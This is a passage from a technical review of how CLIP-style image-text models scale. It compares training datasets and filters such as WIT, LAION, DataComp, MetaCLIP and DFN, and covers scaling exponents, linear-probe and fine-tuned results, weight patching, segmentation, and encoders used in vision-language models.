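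Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) came close to this test in *DataComp*. They collected CommonPool, 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl, and trained models on differently filtered versions of it, keeping the architecture, training settings and samples seen fixed. The table gives scores for L/14 after 12.8 billion samples seen. The scores for WIT and LAION-2B come from *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023). The retrieval column averages scores on MS-COCO, Flickr30K and WinoGAViL, a test of associations between words and pictures.

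| Training data | ImageNet | Retrieval | 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIT-400M | 75.5 | 54.3 | 61.7 |
| LAION-2B | 73.1 | 58.9 | 60.1 |
| CommonPool, no filter | 72.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| CommonPool, LAION's filter | 75.5 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| CommonPool, top 30% by L/14 similarity | 76.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |

These results don't fit the explanation well. CommonPool with LAION's filter matches WIT on ImageNet and beats it by 7.7 points on retrieval, so the filter does not seem to hold back classification. Compared with no filter, it cuts both ImageNet error and retrieval error by 12%. Even the unfiltered pool beats WIT on retrieval, which suggests that WIT is unusually weak at retrieval, not that LAION's filter makes its models unusually strong.

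Filtering with L/14 favours classification over retrieval, as the hypothesis predicts. But this filter also kept three times as many pairs as LAION's, including pairs with non-English captions. In runs one tenth as long, simple rules that didn't use CLIP raised retrieval from 41.9% to 48.0% by keeping only English captions of reasonable length and images of reasonable size. Caption language may therefore matter more for these English tests than the choice of CLIP model.

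A second complication is that CommonPool with LAION's own filter beats LAION-2B by 2.4 points, although the two sources gave almost equal ImageNet accuracy in the shorter runs (55.7% and 55.3%). CommonPool may be the better source for large models, or Gadre and colleagues may have had better training settings at this scale. WIT also leads LAION-2B by 2.4 points at L/14, so if the settings caused the CommonPool gap, some of the apparent effect of data on the WIT and LAION exponents is not due to data.

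MetaCLIP offers another test because its builders tried to reproduce OpenAI's collection method. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes it as a reconstruction of the query list behind WIT. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three B/16 models that each saw 12.8 billion samples from about 400 million pairs. The retrieval scores are Recall@1, the share of queries whose top result is correct, averaged over both directions of search.

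| Dataset | ImageNet | MS-COCO | Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIT-400M | 68.3 | 42.8 | 72.2 |
| LAION-400M | 67.1 | 46.9 | 74.6 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 70.8 | 48.2 | 76.7 |

MetaCLIP beats LAION on classification, as expected if choosing pairs by keyword helps with ImageNet. It also beats LAION on retrieval, so this method can't by itself explain WIT's weakness on retrieval. The cause may be the websites OpenAI searched or the captions it kept, but outsiders can't examine either.

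### How the newer filters work

MetaCLIP selects data without a trained model, by matching captions against the list of keywords and keeping at most 20,000 pairs for each. If 50 million captions contained a common word and 3,000 contained a rare one, MetaCLIP would keep one in 2,500 of the first group and all of the second. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes this as resampling that brings the distribution of keywords closer to uniform. The method uses no benchmark images, although ImageNet's class names are presumably among the keywords.

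DataComp-1.4B is the subset of CommonPool that passes two filters. One keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest image-text similarity according to OpenAI's L/14. The other keeps English captions, sorts the images into 100,000 clusters and retains only the clusters closest to an ImageNet training image. Gadre and colleagues had already removed near-duplicates of the test images from the pool, so the clustering filter could favour images that resemble ImageNet but should not have admitted copies of the test images.

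DFN stands for data filtering network, a model trained specifically to choose pairs. Fang and colleagues started with OpenAI's B/32 and trained it on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions. They then fine-tuned it on the training sets of ImageNet, MS-COCO and Flickr30K, and kept the 15% of CommonPool it scored highest. They had found that a CLIP model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it filters. A model with ImageNet accuracy 30% lower than OpenAI's could filter just as well. Mixing even a little unfiltered web data into a filter's training set, however, made the filter much worse.

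Nezhurina and colleagues compare L/14 models trained on all these datasets. The last column is Recall@5 for finding images from captions.

| Dataset | Samples seen | Passes | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 15 | 75.2 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| WIT-400M | 12.8 billion | 32 | 75.5 | 69.8 | 60.0 |
| DataComp-1.4B | 12.8 billion | 9 | 79.2 | 72.1 | 69.9 |
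| MetaCLIP-2.5B | 12.8 billion | 5 | 79.2 | 72.6 | 71.4 |
| DFN-2B | 12.8 billion | 6 to 7 | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.2 |

The LAION-2B model saw 13 billion samples, almost three times as many as the others, but had the lowest ImageNet accuracy at 73.1%, 8.3 points below DFN. MetaCLIP matched DataComp on ImageNet without using any ImageNet images, so reaching that accuracy does not require a dataset that targets the benchmark.

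### Does selecting for ImageNet steepen the curve?

A filter that favours pictures like ImageNet's could make the curve steeper on that benchmark without improving models in general. The table below gives ImageNet accuracies, in percent, at several scales, which makes it possible to check this. At each step, Gadre and colleagues made the pool and the number of samples seen ten times larger and also used a larger model. A given filter keeps a similar share of the pool each time, so the number of passes over the filtered data stays about the same. Fang and colleagues followed the same design for DFN.

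| | No filter | LAION's filter | Top 30% by L/14 | DataComp | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, 128 million seen | 17.6 | 23.0 | 27.3 | 29.7 | 37.1 |
| B/16, 1.28 billion seen | 45.9 | 55.3 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 67.8 |
| L/14, 12.8 billion seen | 72.3 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Exponent, last two runs | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Same, above an 11.1% floor | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

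Under a plain power law, the unfiltered pool improves fastest between the two largest scales. With the 11.1% error floor from the 2025 fit, DFN improves fastest, because the same change in accuracy removes a larger share of its error above the floor. The ranking of the exponents therefore depends on the assumed floor, which is uncertain. Under either formula, the exponents differ by at most 0.04, while the accuracies at the largest scale differ by up to 9 points. When the pool is the same, filtering mainly changes the level of accuracy rather than the rate of improvement.

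DFN and DataComp show this most clearly. DFN's error is 11%, 13% and 11% lower than DataComp's at the three scales, almost the same proportion over a 1,200-fold range of compute. Its lead shrinks from 7.4 to 4.7 to 2.2 points because there is less error left to remove at larger scales.

The same floor does not explain the gap between WIT and LAION, however. With that floor, the B/32 and L/14 models give exponents of 0.26 for WIT-400M and 0.20 for LAION-400M.

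Fang and colleagues also tested the effect of benchmark data directly, by not fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet, MS-COCO and Flickr30K. They then scored B/16 models trained on the resulting datasets.

| | ImageNet | Shifted ImageNet sets | Retrieval | 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 billion seen, filter not fine-tuned | 62.4 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 55.0 |
| 1.28 billion seen, filter fine-tuned | 67.8 | 54.0 | 53.4 | 56.0 |
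| 12.8 billion seen, filter not fine-tuned | 72.9 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 61.2 |
| 12.8 billion seen, filter fine-tuned | 76.2 | 62.3 | 61.1 | 60.9 |

Fine-tuning the filter cut ImageNet error by 14% in the shorter runs and 12% in the longer ones. The scaling exponent estimated from the two run lengths is 0.14 without fine-tuning and 0.13 with it, a difference that noise could easily produce. Selecting data towards ImageNet therefore lowered the error curve without steepening it, at least for this model size. In the longer runs, fine-tuning the filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.3 points but slightly lowered the average over 38 tasks, so DFN's ImageNet score makes the data look somewhat better overall than it is.

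DataComp's ImageNet-cluster filter had a similar effect. Adding it to the L/14 similarity filter cut ImageNet error by 13% with 1.28 billion samples seen and by 12% with 12.8 billion.

Resembling ImageNet isn't enough to make data good, though. In small runs, Fang and colleagues trained classifiers to pick out ImageNet-like pictures from the web and used them as filters. Models trained on the filtered data scored 24.2% and 26.6% on ImageNet. The score was 28.9% when they used a filter trained on CC12M that checked whether image and caption matched.

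### DataComp, DFN and Re-LAION compared by task

In the 2025 runs of Nezhurina and colleagues, both CLIP and MaMMUT improved more strongly on ImageNet with DataComp than with Re-LAION. On MS-COCO retrieval, the two datasets gave similar curves, with Re-LAION slightly ahead. DFN outperformed both datasets on both tasks. DataComp thus roughly combined WIT's trend on classification with LAION's on retrieval, which shows that one dataset can scale well on both.

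The team describes DataComp and DFN as having "stronger scalability", but the evidence that they give lower error is better than the evidence that their error falls faster with scale. The DFN runs stop at about 300 million samples and 10¹¹ GFLOPs, and over such a short range it is hard to tell a difference in slope from a difference in level. The controlled runs of Fang and colleagues, which extend to 40 times as many samples, suggest that DFN's advantage over DataComp on ImageNet is mostly a difference in level.

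For retrieval with DataComp, the fitted curve has an exponent of 0.230 and a floor of 21.6%. The exponent is almost the same as the 0.227 for ImageNet, but the higher floor makes total error fall more slowly. At 10¹² GFLOPs, total error has a log-log slope of 0.07, close to the 0.08 that Cherti and colleagues measured for LAION. The two studies' results therefore agree on both retrieval and ImageNet, even though their formulas differ.

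DFN's advantage on retrieval may depend on having enough different pairs. Liang and colleagues trained B/16 models for 2.56 billion samples on either 298 million pairs from LAION-400M or 130 million pairs chosen by DFN. The DFN model led by 5.1 points on ImageNet (72.6% against 67.5%) but trailed on retrieval, by 0.3 points on MS-COCO and 2.6 on Flickr30K. Training repeated each DFN pair about 20 times on average, and each LAION pair about 9 times.

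### Shifted test sets

The largest difference between WIT and LAION in the 2022 study was on the shifted versions of ImageNet, where the exponent was 0.24 for WIT and 0.13 for LAION. These figures are based on an average over five very different tests, so trends on the individual tests may differ widely. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are for LAION-2B models with 34 billion samples seen, and the last two compare B/16 models with 12.8 billion samples seen, using scores from Liang and colleagues.

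| Test | B/32, LAION-2B | H/14, LAION-2B | Exponent | B/16, LAION-400M | B/16, WIT-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.5 | 78.0 | 0.13 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.7 | 66.6 | 0.10 | 52.4 | 48.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.2 | 70.8 | 0.11 | 59.6 | 61.9 |
| ObjectNet | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0.16 | 50.8 | 55.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 25.4 | 59.2 | 0.19 | 33.2 | 50.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 76.5 | 89.3 | 0.24 | 77.9 | 77.7 |

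The exponents range from 0.10 to 0.24 even though the models and data are the same in every row. An average exponent of 0.13 for "robustness" is therefore not a reliable estimate for any one kind of shift.

At B/16, WIT leads LAION by 16.8 points on ImageNet-A, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of its lead on the five-test average. LAION is 4.2 points better on sketches. WIT's steep exponent on the average may therefore depend heavily on a single unusual test, and it is weaker evidence of general robustness than it looks.

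Better filters also help less on distribution-shifted test sets as scale grows. DFN's average lead over DataComp on six such sets falls from 5.9 points to 3.2 and then 0.9 across the three scales. Its error is 8%, 7% and 3% lower than DataComp's in relative terms. The relative reduction on ImageNet held steady, so ImageNet results alone would overestimate how much of DFN's advantage carries over to other kinds of images in large runs.

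The effect of ImageNet data also depends on how it is used. Fang and colleagues compared adding ImageNet's training images directly to the model's training data with using them only to fine-tune the filter. Adding them directly gave much higher accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but no improvement on ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R. Using them in the filter improved accuracy on ImageNet and all five shifted test sets. The filtered pairs still come from the whole web, which probably keeps the model from learning features specific to ImageNet's photographs.

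### Mixing and rebalancing sources

Most of these datasets come from Common Crawl. Adding other sources can help, but the benefit depends on the quality of the existing data. In runs of 1.28 billion samples, Gadre and colleagues added four outside datasets, including Shutterstock pictures and captioned Reddit images, to CommonPool pairs that had passed a similarity filter. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points. When they added 109 million outside pairs in runs of 12.8 billion samples, the gain was at most 1.2 points. The gain may have shrunk because a fixed number of extra pairs makes up a smaller share of a larger training set.

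Adding good data to well-filtered data had almost no effect on accuracy. When Fang and colleagues combined DFN-2B with the 357 million verified pairs used to train its filter, L/14's ImageNet accuracy went from 81.4% to 81.3% and its average over 38 tasks from 66.9% to 67.0%. Adding the same pairs to data filtered with OpenAI's B/32 gave only 77.4% on ImageNet. The verified pairs improved the final model much more when used to train the filter than when added to the model's own training data.

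Changing the balance of topics within one source can also have a large effect. Liang and colleagues grouped the images in a dataset into 50,000 clusters of similar pictures and drew a number of samples from each according to

$$S_i = T\,\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of images in cluster i, $S_i$ the number drawn from it and T the total drawn per pass. With α = 1, every image has the same chance of selection, and with α = 0, every cluster supplies the same number of samples. The team chose α = 0.2. A cluster of a million images then supplies about four times as many samples as a cluster of a thousand, instead of a thousand times as many. The model sees a new draw on each pass, so it can eventually see most of the large clusters.

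In short test runs, α = 0.2 gave 39.2% on ImageNet, compared with 33.8% for random sampling and 38.5% for equal clusters. In longer runs, training on a fixed random half of the DFN-filtered data gave 64.5%, drawing a new random half on each pass gave 66.2%, and adding the cluster formula gave 69.2%. On a test of 290 rare categories, the three scores were 35.5%, 36.2% and 46.5%, so almost all of the gain on rare categories came from rebalancing the data with the cluster formula.

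With 2.56 billion samples from LAION-400M, the method was 13.8 points more accurate than ordinary sampling at recognising bird species but about 5 points less accurate at recognising car models.

The team also trained rebalanced models for three lengths of time, which gives a rate of improvement for each source. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for B/16. Every run ended with the same short stage at higher resolution.

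| Samples in the main stage | LAION-400M | DFN-filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 billion | 61.5 | 69.2 |
| 1.28 billion | 65.0 | 71.3 |
| 2.56 billion | 67.5 | 72.6 |
| Exponent | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Here the better-filtered data has the lower exponent, and its lead falls from 7.7 points to 5.1. Its proportional reduction in error also shrinks, from 20% to 16%, whereas DFN's proportional lead over DataComp is steady. The DFN-filtered set has fewer than half as many pairs, so its models repeat data more than twice as often. As Goyal and colleagues' formula predicts, the advantage of a small, strictly filtered set shrinks in longer runs. The exponent for a data source therefore depends on how many different pairs remain after filtering as well as on how good they are.

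## Do linear-probe and fine-tuned results scale the same way as zero-shot results?

On ImageNet, increasing model size reduces linear-probe and fine-tuned error by about the same proportion as zero-shot error up to L/14, but not beyond it. Among the models that Cherti and colleagues trained on 34 billion samples of LAION-2B, going from B/32 to L/14 cut zero-shot error by 26%, linear-probe error by 28% and fine-tuned error by 27%. For OpenAI's models, the cuts were 33%, 36% and 33%. The reductions match less closely on other tasks.

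Zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy don't always change together. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, oversized text encoders lowered zero-shot accuracy but not the accuracy of linear probes, which use only the image encoder.

### Linear probes

Cherti and colleagues trained their probes without data augmentation. For every model and dataset, they tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length and kept the best. They did this only for models with at least 13 billion samples seen. The columns give accuracy in percent with 10 labelled images per class, 25 per class, and the full training set.

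| Model | Data, samples seen | ImageNet, 10 | 25 | full | CIFAR-100, 10 | 25 | full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | WIT-400M, 13 billion | 59.2 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 63.9 | 70.6 | 80.0 |
| B/32 | LAION-400M, 13 billion | 59.4 | 65.2 | 74.9 | 70.5 | 75.2 | 82.9 |
| B/32 | LAION-2B, 34 billion | 62.4 | 68.0 | 76.9 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| B/16 | WIT-400M, 13 billion | 65.4 | 71.0 | 79.8 | 68.9 | 74.7 | 82.4 |
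| B/16 | LAION-400M, 13 billion | 64.5 | 69.9 | 78.7 | 72.0 | 77.2 | 84.1 |
| L/14 | WIT-400M, 13 billion | 73.5 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 81.9 | 87.1 |
| L/14 | LAION-400M, 13 billion | 70.9 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 78.1 | 82.5 | 88.0 |
| L/14 | LAION-2B, 34 billion | 73.9 | 77.5 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 90.1 |
| H/14 | LAION-2B, 34 billion | 75.8 | 79.1 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 87.8 | 91.4 |
| g/14 | LAION-2B, 13 billion | 74.9 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 87.8 | 91.1 |

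For all ten models, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet lies between that of linear probes trained on 10 and 25 images per class. H/14, for example, scores 78.0% zero-shot, 75.8% with 10 images per class and 79.1% with 25. On CIFAR-100, the LAION-2B models' zero-shot accuracy is about the same as that of a probe trained on 10 images per class. The number of images needed to match zero-shot accuracy hardly changes with model size, which is another sign that zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy grow together.

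The next table gives the scaling exponent from B/32 to L/14, calculated from the errors and the 11.9-fold rise in compute per sample.

| Test | WIT-400M | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet, 10 per class | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet, full | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 per class | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, full | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

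On ImageNet, WIT's curve is therefore steeper for linear probes as well as for zero-shot accuracy. A probe doesn't use the text encoder, so WIT's advantage must lie at least partly in the image features and can't come entirely from captions that happen to match ImageNet's class names. OpenAI's L/14 beats the LAION-2B g/14 on the full ImageNet probe, 84.4% to 84.1%, although g/14 needs more than three times the compute per sample.

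On CIFAR-100, WIT has the steeper curve but the lower accuracy. From B/32 to L/14, the full-probe error falls by 36% with WIT (from 20.0% to 12.9%) and by 29% with LAION-400M (from 17.1% to 12.0%). WIT still trails by 2.9 points at B/32, 1.7 at B/16 and 0.8 at L/14, so LAION-400M is the better choice for CIFAR-100 at sizes up to L/14. If both trends continued, they would cross at about 5.5 times L/14's compute per sample, close to a G/14, but three models per source are too few to make that estimate reliable.

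The LAION-2B models differ from the LAION-400M models in both dataset size and training length, so the probe results can't separate the effects of the two. Together, the two changes cut CIFAR-100 error by 18% for both B/32 and L/14, but cut ImageNet error by only 8% and 9%, respectively. B/32 trained on LAION-2B scores 1.9 points higher than B/16 trained on LAION-400M on CIFAR-100, but 1.8 points lower on ImageNet.

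These CIFAR-100 results come from frozen encoders, so they are not direct evidence of how fine-tuned accuracy scales. Neither of the two large open studies fine-tuned models on CIFAR-100 across a grid of samples seen and dataset sizes.

Scale reduces probe error much less on VTAB, a collection of 19 varied tasks. The LAION-2B models' average accuracy rises from 71.5% for B/32 to 76.0% for H/14, a 16% cut in error. The same change in model cuts error by 34% on ImageNet and 39% on CIFAR-100.

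### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned only OpenAI's models and the LAION-2B models with 34 billion samples seen, because fine-tuning takes far more compute than training a linear probe. These results can show the effect of model size but not of samples seen or dataset size. The scores below are for images 224 pixels across.

| Model | WIT-400M | LAION-2B | LAION-2B, ImageNet-12k first |
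|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
| B/16 | 85.3 | 85.5 | not run at this size |
| L/14 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| H/14 | no model | 87.6 | 88.3 |

From B/32 to L/14, the LAION-2B models gain 8.7 points zero-shot, 6.5 with a full linear probe and 4.7 after fine-tuning. The gain after fine-tuning is smaller mostly because fine-tuning roughly halves every model's error, so the same proportional improvement amounts to fewer points. The scaling exponents after fine-tuning are 0.13 for LAION-2B and 0.16 for WIT, almost the same as for zero-shot.

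The step from L/14 to H/14 cuts zero-shot error by 11% and probe error by 8%, but fine-tuned error by only 2%, probably in part because ImageNet leaves little room for improvement. On ImageNet-ReaL, which scores the same pictures against corrected labels, fine-tuned accuracy also barely rises, from 90.1% for L/14 to 90.2% for H/14. But on test sets with different pictures, the fine-tuned H/14 makes 14% less error (ImageNet-A) and 9% less error (ImageNet-R), so ImageNet no longer measures the larger model's gains well. Imperfect tuning could also have limited H/14's fine-tuned accuracy, because the recipe uses smaller learning rates for layers nearer the input, and the team had to choose how much smaller for each model size.

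The intermediate stage uses ImageNet-12k, which has 12 million labelled pictures, ten times as many as ImageNet, in about 12,000 classes. This stage added 0.7 points for B/32, 0.6 for L/14 and 0.7 for H/14, but only 0.3 for OpenAI's L/14. The effects on shifted test sets were larger but mixed. The L/14 trained on LAION-2B gained 7.1 points on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs, but lost 3.4 on ImageNet-R and 2.7 on sketches. Training on more labelled photographs seems to improve accuracy on photographs but reduce it on drawings.

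Raising the resolution helped the smallest model more than the extra labels did. With the intermediate stage, the accuracy of B/32 trained on LAION-2B rose from 83.3% at 224 pixels to 85.4% at 384, using three times the compute per image. B/16 reaches about the same accuracy at 224 pixels without the extra labels.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet can also lower a pre-trained model's accuracy on other kinds of images, and the effect depends heavily on model size. The table compares LAION-2B models before and after direct fine-tuning.

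| Test | B/32, zero-shot | B/32, fine-tuned | H/14, zero-shot | H/14, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.5 | 82.6 | 78.0 | 87.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 76.5 | 59.2 | 89.3 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.7 | 49.1 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 25.4 | 22.9 | 59.2 | 65.6 |

Fine-tuning lowers B/32's accuracy by 17 points on ImageNet-R and by a few points on sketches and ImageNet-A. It lowers H/14's accuracy by 6 points on ImageNet-R and raises it on the other two. Accuracy on these three sets therefore rises faster with model size after fine-tuning than before it. On ImageNet-A, the exponent from B/32 to H/14 is 0.19 zero-shot and 0.25 after fine-tuning. On ImageNet itself, fine-tuning makes model size matter less, so a study that reported only ImageNet accuracy would reach the opposite conclusion.

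### Fine-tuning on eight tasks at once

Cherti and colleagues jointly fine-tuned CLIP on eight tasks where its zero-shot accuracy is poor. They alternated batches from the eight tasks and updated only the image encoder. Training was short, with 2,000 batches of 128 images in total, or about 32,000 images per task on average. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Model, data | Cars | Textures (DTD) | Scenes (SUN397) | Satellite (EuroSAT) | Digits (MNIST) | Mean of eight |
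|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, WIT-400M | 59.7 → 72.2 | 44.0 → 79.0 | 63.2 → 73.6 | 45.8 → 98.4 | 48.3 → 99.4 | 48.2 → 88.7 |
| B/32, LAION-400M | 79.2 → 84.1 | 54.5 → 79.0 | 66.3 → 72.8 | 50.9 → 98.0 | 37.4 → 99.6 | 52.3 → 90.1 |
| L/14, WIT-400M | 77.8 → 90.9 | 55.3 → 84.6 | 68.3 → 81.2 | 60.2 → 98.8 | 76.4 → 99.6 | 64.7 → 93.5 |
| L/14, LAION-400M | 89.5 → 92.4 | 60.2 → 84.3 | 71.4 → 79.1 | 61.5 → 98.6 | 76.1 → 99.6 | 65.9 → 93.2 |
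| H/14, LAION-2B | 93.5 → 94.8 | 67.5 → 85.3 | 75.2 → 82.1 | 71.0 → 98.9 | 72.8 → 99.6 | 70.9 → 94.2 |

On MNIST and EuroSAT, every model ends up above 97.9%, so a curve fitted to these scores would mostly fit noise. The same models' zero-shot scores ranged over tens of points. Evidently, even the smallest model could learn the features needed to tell digits apart, and the zero-shot scores varied because some models matched the images to the prompts better than others.

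Cars is the task where the small models still differ widely after fine-tuning. LAION-400M leads WIT by 12.0 points at B/32, 6.1 at B/16 and 1.5 at L/14, and WIT again has the much steeper curve.

For textures and scenes, zero-shot scores are a poor guide to which dataset gives better accuracy after fine-tuning. At all three model sizes, LAION-400M leads WIT by 5 to 10 points zero-shot on textures, but the lead disappears after fine-tuning. On scenes, also at all three sizes, LAION-400M leads by 2 to 3 points zero-shot, but WIT leads by 1 to 2 points after fine-tuning. The scene test has over 100,000 pictures, so chance in the choice of test pictures can't explain the reversal. LAION-400M's captions may have taught its models the names of textures and scenes better without teaching them to tell them apart better.

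The largest models also have similar accuracy after fine-tuning. When pre-trained on LAION-2B, L/14 has a fine-tuned mean of 94.0%, H/14 94.2% and g/14 93.8%, while their zero-shot means range from 64.7% to 70.9%.

### Patching

Fine-tuning on some tasks usually lowers accuracy on others. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, proposed a simple remedy, which is to take a weighted average of the model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

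$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The result is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. As α increases, accuracy on the new task often rises well before accuracy on other tasks starts to fall. Trying many values of α takes no further training. On nine tasks where OpenAI's L/14 did badly, patching the model for each task separately raised accuracy on that task by 15 to 60 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point.

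Patching also keeps the text encoder as the source of the classifier, so the patched model can sort pictures into any classes one can describe, including new ones. When Ilharco and colleagues patched L/14 on half of EuroSAT's classes, accuracy on the other half rose by 7.3 points. Patching doesn't guarantee that every other ability survives, because the experimenter chooses α using particular control tasks. But the results were similar when the team replaced ImageNet with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or two other sets as the control.

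Cherti and colleagues applied the method to their eight-task models. They tried α in steps of 0.1 and, among the values that kept ImageNet accuracy within one point of the original, chose the one with the best average on the eight tasks.

| Model, data | ImageNet, before → after patching | Eight tasks, fine-tuned | Eight tasks, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, WIT-400M | 63.4 → 62.4 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
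| B/32, LAION-400M | 62.9 → 62.3 | 90.1 | 87.0 |
| B/32, LAION-2B | 65.6 → 64.8 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| L/14, WIT-400M | 75.5 → 75.0 | 93.5 | 93.3 |
| L/14, LAION-400M | 72.8 → 71.8 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| L/14, LAION-2B | 75.3 → 74.5 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| H/14, LAION-2B | 78.0 → 77.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 |

Preserving ImageNet accuracy lowers accuracy on the eight tasks by 1.2 to 3.1 points for B/32 and by at most 0.2 for L/14, and does not lower it for H/14. Neither zero-shot nor fine-tuned accuracy alone shows this benefit of scale. Ilharco and colleagues found the same trend with OpenAI's models. Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes a larger network's weights and features proportionally less, so the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights are closer together and their average works better.

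Patching can also replace a good deal of pre-training compute if labelled data is available. In the 2022 patching experiments, a B/32 model patched on all nine tasks beat an unpatched L/14 by 6.1 points in combined accuracy, which gives equal weight to the nine patched tasks and to the control. The B/32 used a twelfth of the compute per image.

### Segmentation after fine-tuning

The densest fine-tuned curve comes from Nezhurina and colleagues. They fine-tuned CLIP and MaMMUT models for segmentation on ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. The models ranged up to size L and had been trained on up to 3.07 billion samples of DataComp-1.4B. Error is 1 minus mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged. All models had the same image size, patch size and simple linear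 decoder.

The fitted curves have the same form as those for zero-shot ImageNet.

| | Exponent | Floor | Error at 10¹⁰ GFLOPs | At 10¹¹ | At 5 × 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.209 | 46.8% | 61.7% | 56.0% | 53.4% |
| MaMMUT | 0.357 | 49.8% | 59.3% | 54.0% | 52.1% |

CLIP's scaling exponent for segmentation is close to the 0.227 for zero-shot ImageNet, but segmentation's high error floor makes its total error fall far more slowly. Between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs, segmentation error drops by 9%, while ImageNet error drops by 30%.

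The floors also matter when comparing CLIP with MaMMUT. Nezhurina and colleagues describe MaMMUT as scaling more strongly on segmentation, and it leads from about 10⁹ GFLOPs to the end of the measurements. But its lead shrinks by almost half over the range in the table. Because MaMMUT's fitted floor is higher, the curves cross again near 6 × 10¹² GFLOPs, roughly ten times beyond the largest run. This crossing is as speculative as any other extrapolation of a floor. Nezhurina and colleagues warn that models cannot be ranked by their exponents when the formula has other terms, and recommend comparing slopes at a given compute instead. At 5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs, CLIP's slope on segmentation is already steeper than MaMMUT's.

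### Contrastive encoders inside vision-language models

Contrastive image encoders now often provide the visual input for language models that answer questions about pictures. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, tested whether larger encoders improve the answers. They trained CLIP models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion image-text pairs selected by MetaCLIP's method. They also trained Web-DINO, a student-teacher model like those of Barseghyan and colleagues, on the same images without captions. They then froze each encoder, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B, tuned the language model on the same question-answering data for every encoder, and averaged the scores on 16 benchmarks.

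| Encoder size | CLIP, question answering | Web-DINO, question answering | Web-DINO, ImageNet probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 | 84.7 |
| 2 billion | 53.0 | 50.8 | 85.2 |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 | 85.7 |
| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 | 86.0 |

CLIP does not improve measurably beyond 2 billion parameters, while Web-DINO improves with each increase in size and overtakes it. The pattern is strongest on charts and text in images. On these tasks, CLIP's average falls from 36.5 to 35.3, while Web-DINO's rises from 23.3 to 31.4, still below CLIP's. Fan and colleagues conclude that image-only training scales better than CLIP.

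The table supports that conclusion for this recipe, but not as a general limit on contrastive training. Two billion samples is very little for a CLIP model of this size, given that OpenAI's much smaller L/14 saw 12.8 billion. All model sizes also used the same training settings. With batches of 32,768, CLIP received about 61,000 weight updates, compared with about 650,000 for Web-DINO. An existing MetaCLIP G-size model that saw 12.8 billion samples scored 54.8 in the same test, above all five CLIP models in the table. SigLIP 2, a contrastive encoder with 400 million parameters that saw 45 billion samples, scored 56.3.

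On the other hand, longer training doesn't seem to remove Web-DINO's advantage at the largest size. In comparisons of 7-billion-parameter models at several numbers of samples seen, Web-DINO always had a higher average than CLIP. Its average rose from 51.0 after 1 billion images to 55.2 after 8 billion. So there is fairly good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter CLIP makes poor use of its size, but only weak evidence that contrastive encoders in general have stopped improving.

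Better training images can matter as much as size. Training a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO only on the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents raised its average from 50.8 to 53.7, past the CLIP model of the same size. This training repeated about 26 million images some 77 times. The CLIP model's training data wasn't filtered this way, so the comparison doesn't show that captions are useless for reading charts.

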